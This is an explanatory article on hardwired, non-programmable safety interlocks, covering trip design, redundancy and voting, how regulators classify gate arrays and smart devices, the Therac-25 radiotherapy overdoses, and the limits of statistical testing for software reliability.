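# Non-programmable hardware interlocks around safety-critical control systems

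## How a hardwired interlock works, and what counts as non-programmable

An interlock is a device that blocks or stops an action unless a stated physical condition holds. For example, the door switches of a microwave oven sit in the supply to the part that makes the microwaves, so opening the door cuts its power. Engineers call an interlock hardwired when they build it from fixed circuits or mechanisms, with no software, so that its logic changes only if somebody physically reworks it. Reactors, radiotherapy machines, chemical works and power grids all have hardwired interlocks, usually next to a far more capable controller that runs the machine. The interlock's narrower job is to cut off the dangerous energy when a measured quantity passes a limit, whatever the controller commands.

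### A heater with a cut-out

Suppose an electric heater in a water tank draws too much current for a small switch, so its supply runs through a contactor, a heavy switch that a spring holds open and an electromagnet (the coil) pulls shut. A controller reads the water temperature from its own probe and puts a voltage on the coil when the water needs heating. A thermostat is wired in series between the controller's output and the coil, so the coil's current has to pass through it. The thermostat's contact stays closed while the tank is cool and snaps open at 90 °C.

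If the controller fails and keeps commanding heat, the water eventually reaches 90 °C. At that temperature, a strip of two bonded metals inside the thermostat bends far enough to snap the contact open. The coil loses its current, the spring opens the contactor, and the heater turns off. The controller is still commanding heat, but no signal it sends can close the thermostat contact.

This tank illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The thermostat is the sensor, and the contactor is the actuator, the part that does the physical work. The controller and its probe are the control system. The equipment that shuts the heater down is the protection system, and its automatic shutdown of the heater is a trip. A demand is any occasion when the tank needs a trip. *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives a test for telling protection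 from control. It compares protection to a net under a tightrope walker, which could be removed without affecting the walk.

A trip takes the machine to a safe state, a condition it can enter and stay in without causing harm. For a heater, that state is "off". For a reactor, ONR's *Glossary of terms* (2026) includes continued removal of heat after the chain reaction has stopped. Some machines have no safe state.

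If the wire to the coil breaks, the coil loses its current and the heater turns off even though the water isn't too hot. This false trip is a nuisance, but it is safe. Engineers call this arrangement de-energise-to-trip. The heater can run only while current flows through the coil, so a hot tank, a broken wire or a dead power supply will each turn it off. A designer could instead have the thermostat close a circuit that drives the contactor open. The heater could then run for years with a broken trip wire, and nobody would discover the fault until the tank overheated and the heater stayed on.

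De-energising a contactor does not cut the power if its contacts have welded together, as sometimes happens because they carry heavy currents. In the circuit described so far, the controller and the trip use the same contactor to switch the heater, so a weld both overheats the tank and disables the trip. Where one failure can both start an accident and disable the defence against it, ONR tells its inspectors to allow no credit for the defence unless the operator can show that the shared part does no harm. The usual solution is to add a second contactor in series with the first, on a circuit that only the thermostat controls.

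That second contactor will stay closed for months while the first does the daily switching. Its contacts can weld too, and nothing would show it. ONR classifies faults by whether they are safe or dangerous and whether they are revealed or hidden, and it regards dangerous, hidden faults as the greatest threat to the safety function. To find them, the operator runs a periodic proof test, warming the thermostat past its limit and checking that the heater loses power.

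Proof testing also lets engineers calculate the protection system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it does not act when needed. Suppose that hidden faults arise at a rate λ of one per hundred years, and that the test interval T is one year. The chance that the cut-out is dead rises from zero just after a test to λT, or 0.01, just before the next. The pfd is the average over the year, λT/2, or 0.005. If the controller runs away once in ten years, the tank overheats about once in two thousand years. Testing twice as often halves the pfd, but only if the test exercises the whole chain. Hearing the contactor click, for example, does not confirm that its main contacts opened.

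A serious cut-out differs from a household one in two more ways. The thermostat contact recloses once the water cools, so with a stuck controller the heater would cycle at its limit indefinitely, placing a new demand on the protection each time. ONR therefore wants the trip to stay in force until a person resets it. The limit also needs a margin. If harm begins at 100 °C, the thermostat reads up to 3 °C low, and the hot element adds another 4 °C after the power goes off, then the highest setting that works in theory is 93 °C. A designer who allows for drift over the years will pick 90 °C.

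### Several channels and a vote

A single thermostat has no backup if it fails. Where a failure would be more dangerous, designers install several complete channels, each with its own sensor and logic, and combine their results by voting. *FPGA Based Reactor Protection System Architecture* (Verrastro, Estryk and colleagues, 2014) describes the protection system for Argentina's RA-10 research reactor, which has three channels. Each channel compares its own readings with fixed limits and passes the results to the other two, and the system trips when two of the three agree. One of its trips drops all the control and safety rods into the core. The protection system takes priority over the control system, as the thermostat does over the heater's controller.

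At a time t after the last test, each channel is dead with probability λt. The vote fails if at least two are dead, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance of failure is about 3(λt)². Averaged over the test interval T, this is (λT)². With the heater's numbers that is 1 in 10,000, against 1 in 200 for a single channel. This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, and much of the argument about protection systems is about whether they do. Requiring more channels to agree also reduces false trips but makes missed trips more likely.

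### From springs to networks

A trip does not require electricity. In a relief valve, a spring presses a disc onto an opening. When the pressure overcomes the spring, the disc lifts and the fluid escapes. The overspeed bolt of a steam turbine is a weight, slightly off-centre in the shaft, that a spring holds in place. At about ten per cent above normal speed, centrifugal force overcomes the spring and the bolt jumps out and strikes a latch. The latch releases the steam valves, which slam shut.

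Relays are small contactors. Their contacts form an AND when wired in series and an OR when wired in parallel, and a cabinet of relays can hold quite elaborate trip logic. *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency guide for designers of backup trip systems, catalogues the technologies that followed relays. An analogue comparator switches its output when a sensor's voltage crosses a reference voltage. Fixed solid-state logic does the same job as a relay cabinet, using electronic gates and timers on circuit boards. It has no moving parts, whereas relays are sensitive to vibration and earthquakes. None of these technologies can in practice do arithmetic, so they suit simple limits such as "open above 90 °C".

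Magnetic-core logic, an older related technology, is designed to fail safe. It produces a continuous train of pulses while all is well, and a dead component stops the pulses, which causes a trip. The IAEA considers such circuits inherently fail-safe, with no need for extra test equipment. That may be too generous, because ONR's example of a dangerous hidden fault is a pulse circuit that starts to oscillate by itself and so keeps producing normal-looking pulses after the real signal has gone.

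Field-programmable gate arrays are further along. These chips contain logic elements and a grid of possible connections between them, and the customer, not the chip maker, chooses which connections to use. That pattern may be stored in anti-fuses (links formed permanently during programming), in flash memory, or in SRAM, which loses its contents at power-off and reloads them from another chip. Safety-rated programmable controllers, which are industrial computers with built-in self-checks and a certificate for safety use, come next, followed by ordinary computers on a network.

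| Device | What holds its logic | What changes the logic | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve, overspeed bolt | Springs, weights, geometry | Different parts | A fitter at the machine |
| Relays | Wiring between coils and contacts | Rewiring | An electrician at the cabinet |
| Analogue comparator | Component values and wiring | Soldering or a new board | A technician at the cabinet |
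| Fixed solid-state logic | Tracks and wires between gates | Rewiring or a new board | A technician at the cabinet |
| Gate array with anti-fuses | Permanent links in the chip | A new chip | The designer, plus whoever fits the chip |
| Gate array with flash or SRAM | A stored configuration | A new configuration file | Anyone with the tool and access to the port |
| Safety-rated programmable controller | A program in memory | A download from an engineering workstation | An engineer with the workstation and its password or key, or someone who has obtained them |
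| Networked computer | Application and operating system | An update, an edit or an intrusion | Anyone with sufficient rights on the network, lawful or not |

The IAEA rates ease of modification as low for all hardwired technologies and anti-fuse gate arrays, and as high for flash and SRAM gate arrays and computers. By that measure, anti-fuse arrays would count as hardwired and flash and SRAM arrays as programmable, but regulators have mostly drawn the line elsewhere.

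### A gate array configured once

An anti-fuse array configured at the factory can be changed only by replacing the chip, so it counts as hardwired if the term means that the logic changes only by physical rework. Verrastro and colleagues go further and call the RA-10 system "full hardware", although half of its gate arrays keep their configuration in SRAM and the other half in flash, both of which can be rewritten. They argue that a gate array leaves much less to verify because it runs all its logic in parallel, with no processor switching between tasks and fetching instructions from memory.

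By contrast, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) instructs British inspectors to treat gate arrays in the same way as software, because of how they are designed. An engineer writes the logic in a hardware description language, as text much like a computer program, and software tools translate it into a pattern of connections. A slip in the text, or a bug in a tool, ends up in every chip. This is a systematic fault, meaning a mistake in specification, design or code that is present in every copy of the equipment. Making the connections permanent does not remove it. The US federal nuclear regulator, NRC, has a report that lists gate-array design practices it considers potentially unsafe.

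Official terminology is changing in the same way. In July 2026 ONR (2026) consulted on a revision of its safety principles that replaces "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems" and names gate arrays in the explanation. It planned to publish the final text by the end of the year. The British Defence Safety Authority's code, *Software and Programmable Hardware* (DSA, 2026), already puts both under one heading, "Programmable Elements".

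Whether a chip counts as hardwired depends more on its size than on whether its configuration is permanent. The IAEA counts programmable array logic, a family of configurable chips, as hardwired, even though some of these chips contain switches that a user can set again. They are small, with perhaps ten inputs, eight outputs and a few hundred gates. A larger array might also be acceptable if its logic is simple enough for engineers to test every combination of inputs and internal states. But a designer can also lay out an entire microprocessor inside a gate array, and the IAEA considers such an array as exposed to shared design faults as any computer.

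So "hardwired" implies two properties, both of which relays have. Nobody can change the logic remotely, and someone can check all of it beforehand. A one-time programmable gate array is close to a relay in security, but closer to software when it comes to finding design mistakes. The IAEA grants that such chips offer an attacker fewer openings than a conventional computer. A regulator can therefore classify these arrays differently for security and for design review without being inconsistent.

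The RA-10 designers seem to accept this in practice. Verrastro and colleagues concede that modern requirements such as online monitoring add complexity and therefore the risk of shared faults. They build the complex modules in two versions, using separate design groups, chip makers and design tools, and the versions continuously check each other. The final two-out-of-three vote is hardwired, and the operator's manual trip signals go directly to that stage.

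### A relay circuit with firmware in its sensor

If the tank's bimetal thermostat is replaced with an electronic temperature sensor that drives a relay, the relay, wiring and contactors are still hardwired. But firmware, the small fixed program inside the sensor, now determines whether the water is too hot. If a bug freezes the reading at 70 °C, the relay stays closed while the tank boils. Three such sensors with a two-out-of-three vote do not help much if they are all the same model, because they all contain the same bug.

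Engineers call such parts smart devices. IAEA's *Safe Use of Smart Devices in Systems Important to Safety* (2023) describes them as devices with one simple main function, which the user can configure through a few parameters but cannot reprogram. ONR treats a smart device as a computer-based system that needs the corresponding justification, even though its owner cannot modify its functions. The manufacturer can still introduce faults through the firmware, which it wrote and may revise between batches, and it often will not show anyone the source code.

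Some of this firmware is hard to find. The IAEA warns of digital modules buried in otherwise non-digital equipment, where even the supplier may not know how the module fails, and of undocumented features that a manufacturer added for other industries. But smart devices are getting harder to avoid, because the nuclear market is small and manufacturers are dropping their analogue lines. Even a basic device like a reverse-power relay, which trips when power flows the wrong way, now comes with a processor. Smart devices also have advantages. A smart sensor can detect many of its own failures and signal them at once, whereas an analogue sensor's failure may go unnoticed until the next proof test. It can also replace a chain of analogue modules, each with its own chance of failing, when a limit has to vary with the average of several readings.

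The problem is not settled. The British version of the EPR, a reactor from the French companies EDF and AREVA, gained a backup called the "Non-Computerised Safety System", but its design still contained smart devices. The regulator wanted an agreed way of justifying them before nuclear safety-related construction began. ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) records that the companies submitted a method for qualifying such devices during the later work on each site, and that the inspector accepted this as enough to close the issue. More than a decade later, Rousse (2025), in *COTS computer-based devices*, calls the qualification of off-the-shelf devices an ongoing challenge for British licensees. A claim that a trip is hardwired therefore has to cover the whole chain, from the sensor in the water to the contacts that break the current.

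### A limit that someone can adjust

Many thermostats have a dial that sets the temperature at which the contact opens. Turning it from 90 °C to 130 °C doesn't change the logic, so the thermostat is still hardwired in the strict sense, but it no longer protects the tank.

Being adjustable should not by itself disqualify a device. Relief valves have adjusting screws and comparators have trimmers because they need to be calibrated. The important difference is how a setting can be changed. To turn a screw under a sealed cap, a person has to be at the machine with a tool, and the next proof test will reveal the change. A digital parameter may be open to anyone with a handheld programmer or, on some devices, a communication link. The IAEA suggests three levels of access to smart devices: one for reading the settings without any risk of altering them, one for routine tests, and one for changing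 the values that matter to safety. It also suggests controlling access with a password or a physical key, preferably with a remote signal whenever someone has write access.

Some designs fall in between. The RA-10 operator can use simple on-off lines to select the reactor's operating state, which also selects one of several groups of limits. The operator can pick the wrong group but cannot type in a new number, so there are few possible mistakes and the designers can analyse each one.

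None of these classifications implies that software is unsuitable. ONR considers a temperature trip on a microprocessor and finds no inherent conflict with its demand for simplicity, because a program that reads one input, compares it with a stored limit and sets one output is hardly complex, and a long-established chip's record can justify confidence in it. ONR's concern is that owners then want several trips in one processor, plus communications and self-tests, and the understanding that justified the confidence is lost.

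### One crane, three systems

The polar crane at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in south-west England, spans much of this range. It runs on a circular rail high inside the reactor building. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* inspection record of September 2025, the crane has two programmable controllers, one of safety class 2 and one of class 3, and a hardwired safety system of class 1, the highest. In ONR's scheme, a class 3 system should fail on between one in ten and one in a hundred demands, a class 2 system on between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, and a class 1 system on between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

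The inspection examined whether software changes made during testing had been carried through. Engineers had changed the controllers' programs "live" during factory and commissioning tests as problems came up, and ONR wanted to know whether all those changes were in the version that will run when the crane handles loads with a possible nuclear consequence. The inspector traced two modifications and found that one, in the class 3 controller, was only partly in place. The inspector expected commissioning tests to catch such an error and rated the arrangements satisfactory, though the contractor still lacked a written procedure for deciding what to retest after a change. At the time, the crane was lifting only construction loads and had not yet been commissioned for nuclear lifts.

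## Keeping the interlock independent of the controller: the Therac-25 accidents

The hardwired safety system on the Hinkley Point crane is only useful if the two programmable controllers beside it cannot stop it from acting. Engineers call a protection system independent of a controller if no fault, output or command of the controller can prevent the trip. This definition covers anything the controller might do, including things nobody has thought of, so an engineer can check for independence without knowing how the controller works. For the water heater described earlier, the engineer assumes the worst possible signal on every wire leaving the controller and checks whether the thermostat still cuts the power at 90 °C.

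The estimate that the tank would overheat once in 2,000 years also depended on the two failures being independent. It multiplied one runaway in ten years by a 0.005 chance of a dead cut-out, which is valid only if a runaway does not make a dead cut-out more likely. If one runaway in ten also disabled the cut-out, the tank would overheat about once in 96 years. Even a cut-out that never failed by itself would only improve that to once in 100 years.

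Designers can lose independence in several ways, often while trying to save a part:

- The cut-out reads the controller's own probe. A probe stuck at 70 °C keeps the heater on and also hides the overheating.
- Both draw on one power supply. De-energise-to-trip covers a supply that dies, but not one that drifts and takes the cut-out's reference voltage with it.
- Both switch the same contactor, whose contacts can weld.
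- Both run on the same processor, so a program that hangs disables the two together.
- The controller can write to the cut-out, for instance to raise its limit to 130 °C. Regulators objected to lower-class systems writing to the protection system in the early EPR design.

ONR normally gives no credit for a defence that the original failure can disable. If a protection system shares parts with a system that has no link to the accident, its inspectors should still normally assume that the protection fails on about one demand in ten. This is because the other system may influence the protection in ways that are hard to predict, and because somebody may modify that system years later without realising that the protection depends on it.

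The 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* also says that nobody should have a ready means of altering a safety system's logic or data, except through secured maintenance provisions under strict control. It asks that faults in control systems should not push a safety system beyond its capability limits, a requirement that mattered a great deal in the Therac-25 accidents.

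### What the turntable did

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

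For shallow tumours, the Therac-25 aimed accelerated electrons directly at the patient, using magnets to sweep the narrow beam back and forth and spread it out. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons into a metal target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped "flattener" evened out the X-ray beam. The flattener absorbs so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needs about a hundred times the electron current. The basic hazard of any such two-mode machine is that the beam can come on at the current used for X-rays without the flattener in place.

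A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. Its third position, called field light, used a mirror and a lamp to show the operator where the beam would land. No beam was supposed to come on in that position, so it had no ion chamber to measure the dose. Three microswitches sent the turntable's position to the computer as a three-bit signal.

AECL had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR: the Therac-6, which produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20, which produced both X-rays and electron beams. Each was an older CGR machine with a minicomputer added for convenience, and the hardware could run without it. Both kept the usual hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that enforced safe operation of the rest of the machine.

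AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of that hardware. The same computer now moved the turntable, read the microswitches, checked the turntable's position and turned on the beam. One of its routines let operators change the interlock limits. The machine still had an interlock system that removed power after certain hardware faults, but no separate device checked that the turntable matched the beam.

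AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a justification.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment is around 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

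| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | Harm to the patient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Probably software; AECL blamed a microswitch |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | No figure, but less than in 1987 | Chronic ulcer, later repaired by surgery | Unknown |
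| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Editing fault |
| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | Brain injury; died after three weeks | Editing fault |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April from complications; already had terminal cancer | Counter fault |

In the first accident at Tyler, the operator had little information about what was happening to the patient. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. The prescription was for 180 rads of electrons. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor back up, changed it to "e", and pressed the return key through the remaining entries. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose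 of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The computer treated this as a pause that could be cleared with a single key, which the operator pressed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose arrived.

The displayed dose was low because the controller had produced a beam too intense for the ion chambers to measure. The chambers saturated, so the machine displayed the worst overdoses as underdoses.

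The machine had an automatic shut-off, but it required three high readings in a row and took 0.3 seconds. The software also set how fast the beam pulsed, so the dose a patient received before the shut-off depended on the same controller that had caused the overdose.

### The two software faults

AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54 after the first Tyler accident, and the hospital put the machine back into service. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could trigger it at will. The trick was to type quickly. AECL's later description of the code explains why:

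1. The operator enters "x" and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine stores the mode in a shared two-byte variable and sets a flag meaning that data entry is complete.
2. A set-up routine reads one of the two bytes, loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The program should catch edits during those eight seconds. But it only checks for them while a second flag is set, and a timing subroutine clears that flag at the end of its first run, with more magnets still to set.
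4. The operator moves back up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the eight seconds are over. The screen now shows electrons.
5. A different routine reads the other byte and moves the turntable to the electron position.
6. The set-up routine finishes, finds the data-entry flag set and moves on. The beam settings are still those for X-rays.

The beam then came on at X-ray strength with no target or flattener in place. The software seems to have had no check comparing the two halves of the variable.

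The second fault was a counter overflow. While the machine waited for the operator to finish setting up, one routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. The program checked the turntable only if the variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which can count to 255 and then returns to zero, so the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. At Yakima in 1987, the operator had the turntable in the field-light position and apparently gave the "set" command just as the variable returned to zero. The beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path. AECL corrected the fault by storing a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one.

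### The blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same problem. The centre trained students on the machine. Whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. Borger found that the blown fuses coincided with certain ways of editing the settings, and traced them to the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. AECL had borrowed Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25's electron mode, although its quality assurance manager apparently did not know this.

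On the Therac-20 the bug was a nuisance. The independent circuits did not let the beam turn on, so nobody received a dose.

This is close to a natural experiment. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had the same fault, and their operators made the same kind of typing mistake, but only the Therac-20 had a protection system that the computer could not override. The fault occurred repeatedly on the Therac-20, so its protective circuits were actually tested, and they stopped the fault from causing harm. In its worst weeks, the Chicago Therac-20 may have had the fault more often than the two times the fault is known to have injured someone on a Therac-25.

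The comparison has limits, though. It does not cover the counter, because Borger found only the editing fault. The machines had different accelerators and beam energies, and nobody knows how large a dose the Therac-20 would have given without its circuits. Leveson and Turner do not report how many Therac-20s were in use or how many patients they treated, so nobody can calculate accident rates from their account.

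The case is strong evidence for independence, but because the Therac-20's circuits were both independent and hardwired, it can't separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of having no software. A second computer with its own sensors and its own means of cutting the beam might have saved the same patients, if its program did not share the first one's faults.

The interlocks also hid the bug. The centre had put up with the blown fuses since it acquired the machine, and nobody had traced them to the software. A program can build up a good safety record on a machine whose hardware prevents its errors from causing harm, but that record is little evidence that it will be safe on a machine without that hardware. Anyone who runs a hardwired interlock should therefore treat each unexplained trip as a possible sign of a controller fault.

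### What AECL changed

AECL's first repair still relied on the computer to check the turntable's position. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a microswitch, though it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the position code so that a single wrong bit could no longer make the computer misread the position, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent check of the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation regulator requested one in November. AECL did not install it, and four of the six overdoses came after the repair.

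After the Tyler accidents, AECL wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the hazard, and demanded a full plan of corrections. AECL revised the plan several times, and two of its hardware additions are the most relevant to independent interlocks.

One safeguard added after the accidents was a single-pulse shutdown circuit, a new board that compared the ion-chamber signals with a fixed threshold. It blocked the trigger of the beam's power source after one high pulse, whereas the old shut-off had needed three readings. The circuit worked independently of the software, and only administrative staff could reset it. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, because it responds to an excessively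 strong pulse regardless of the cause.

The other was a potentiometer on the turntable. The output of this variable resistor changed continuously with the turntable's angle, giving operators a position signal separate from the three microswitches. The final plan also blocked the beam in the field-light and intermediate positions, and added an interlock with the bending magnet to ensure that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays.

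Neither a turntable position check nor a circuit that relies on ion chambers would have been enough alone. At Tyler the turntable was in the correct position for the electron treatment shown on the screen, so a position check would probably have passed it, but the beam current was wrong. At Yakima in 1987 the turntable was in the one position that had no ion chamber, so the ion-chamber circuit might have missed the overdose. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler, which the Yakima hospital had not yet received, would have prevented the accident there. But users also asked for a fixed ion chamber that measured each pulse, and the Halifax clinic had already installed one on its own. An independent interlock does not help if it measures the wrong quantity. ONR similarly says that a designer protecting against loss of coolant flow should measure the flow, because a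 pump can run at full speed without moving any coolant.

The FDA did not think correcting the known bugs was enough, and on 10 February 1987 it told AECL that the turntable also needed a hardware interlock. An internal FDA memorandum eight days later said that the agency could not possibly find all of the software's failure modes. An inspector who later examined the code found no way for the scanning and energy-selection routines to go wrong, but the routines were too complex to allow much confidence in that finding, so AECL added interlocks there that did not depend on the computer.

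### Causes beyond the missing interlocks

Leveson and Turner list four factors that contributed to the accidents: AECL had no procedure for following up reported incidents, it trusted the software and removed the hardware that backed it up, its software engineering was presumably poor, and its risk assessments were unrealistic. They warn against reducing the accidents to one cause, whether a bug or a missing interlock.

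AECL's failure to investigate early reports seriously probably did as much harm as the Therac-25's design. The physicist at Marietta asked AECL in 1985 whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam, and AECL said it could not. According to Hager, AECL's staff said after the first Tyler accident that they knew of no other overdoses, although they had investigated the Hamilton accident eight months earlier. A serious inquiry in the summer of 1985 might have spared most of the later patients.

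The Therac-20 ran related software with the same bug, but its hardware interlocks protected patients without anyone having to understand the problem first. An interlock is valuable partly because it still works when the organisation around it performs badly. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and should treat all the software in a machine as a single component that can fail.

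Leveson writes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a 1995 textbook, that the claimed reduction in risk of five orders of magnitude may have come from multiplying the failure probability of a microswitch, typically one in 100,000, by those of the other interlocks. This calculation assumes that the interlocks fail independently, but many of those in the Therac-25 were checks in the same program.

Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that many lessons of the accidents had still not been learned thirty years later. Designers of medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons still often replaced hardware interlocks with software, and where they kept the hardware, software often controlled it. Leveson considered the FDA's original response impressive but its follow-through weak, with more effort going into reporting accidents than into preventing them. The article is a short retrospective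 and does not count the designs that dropped hardware interlocks, so it is better evidence that the practice continued than of how common it was.

The retrospective also shows that the Therac-25 was unusual because its known faults were coding errors. Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements, where the program correctly follows a wrong specification. Better programming would not prevent those accidents, but an independent interlock can, as long as its own limit doesn't come from the same specification.

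Leveson goes further and argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a specific software flaw. Her example of a better approach is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost about one submarine every three years before it created the programme in 1963, and had lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the 54 years since. That record reflects the whole programme, so it can't show how much excluding predicted probabilities contributed.

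## How much reliability can be shown for software and for simple hardware

Leveson's refusal to put a probability on a software flaw is a problem for the nuclear industry, because its regulators ask for one. A British class 1 protection system should fail on no more than about one in a thousand demands, and the operator needs evidence for that figure before the reactor starts. The argument for simple hardware is largely that a relay trip's reliability is much easier to demonstrate than a computerised trip's, whether or not the relay is more reliable.

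### Why software failures look random

Software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are there from the start, and that in this sense the program is either correct or incorrect. If it fails on a particular input, it will normally fail on that input every time until somebody fixes it. But nobody knows when the plant will next produce such an input, so failures are still unpredictable. Littlewood (2000) concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that systematic faults need the same probabilistic measures as worn-out parts.

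The two kinds of fault differ in how much one test shows about other cases. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for Britain's nuclear safety advisers, compares software with a bridge. A bridge that survives a load of 10 tonnes will usually survive smaller loads, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a neighbouring one, because software has no simple equivalent of load.

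Replacing a broken relay with an identical one restores the original circuit, but correcting a program changes its design and can introduce a new fault. American telephone engineers once considered a software change too small to need testing, and it brought down long-distance service on the eastern seaboard for several hours.

Simple hardware parts have few failure modes, and those are predictable. Some also give warning before they cause a failure, which software bugs do not. *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), from the American electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, says that corrosion and premature wear develop slowly, so maintenance staff should find them before they disable a whole safety function.

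### How many tests are enough

Suppose a protection system has a pfd of p, and each test is a realistic demand whose result doesn't depend on the tests before it. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the pfd is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a system as bad as p would get through it with a probability of only 1 − C:

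(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 99% confidence and a small p, the number of tests required is roughly 4.6/p. Claiming a failure probability ten times lower therefore requires ten times as many tests. The last column below gives the testing time if each test takes ten minutes and the rig runs continuously.

| Pfd to be shown | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Time at ten minutes each |
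|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 460 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 4,600 | 32 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 46,050 | 320 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 460,500 | 8.8 years |

If the program fails even once during testing, the tester can fix the fault, but nobody can be sure that the fix did not add another. A bad fix can do unlimited damage. Littlewood therefore conservatively treats the corrected program as new and restarts the count of failure-free testing from zero.

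EDF and AREVA first claimed a pfd of 1 in 100,000 for the UK EPR's computerised protection system, then changed the claim to 1 in 10,000. ONR expected 50,000 tests because it considered statistical testing the only way to validate a probabilistic claim for such a complex system. The companies first offered 5,000 tests on real equipment and proposed to study running 50,000 on a simulator. By the formula, 5,000 tests without a failure would give only about 39% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 1 in 10,000.

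ONR kept to its position, and the companies agreed to run 50,000 tests. The protection system has four divisions, which are similar but not identical. The plan was to run 46,500 statistical tests, just over the 46,050 that the formula requires, on equipment set up as one division, and 500 on each of the other three. The remaining 2,000 would target functions not present in all four divisions. Alone, 500 tests without a failure show a probability of failure on demand only slightly better than 1 in 100, so the case for the other three divisions depends heavily on their similarity to the first.

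### The two papers of 1993

Protection systems are a relatively easy case, because they have to work only occasionally. Butler and Finelli considered a harder case, software that controls an aircraft continuously and must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, so a tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

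They also calculated the expected test time when inputs are rare but each still takes a tenth of a second to test. It falls to 1.3 years at one input a day and to 16 days at one a month. They considered these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Even so, regulators can ask for statistical tests of a reactor trip for the same reason, since a plant may need the trip only once in several years, while a test rig can simulate many demands in a day.

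Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that the observer began with no preference among possible failure rates λ. The observer's belief about λ then has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over that belief gives t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t = t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, needs to believe strongly before testing that the program is that reliable.

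Could that belief come from somewhere other than testing? Littlewood and Strigini examined several candidates, and two of them bear directly on protection systems.

Programs become more reliable as engineers remove faults, but each later fix helps less because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Early improvement during debugging therefore can't be assumed to continue at the same rate. In data from several large IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and found that, for five of them, removing just the last bug that had to be removed would take more than 100,000 years.

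Another source of evidence for reliability is the quality of the development process. If a method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next product misses its target is still one in twelve. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone verified that each of those met its target.

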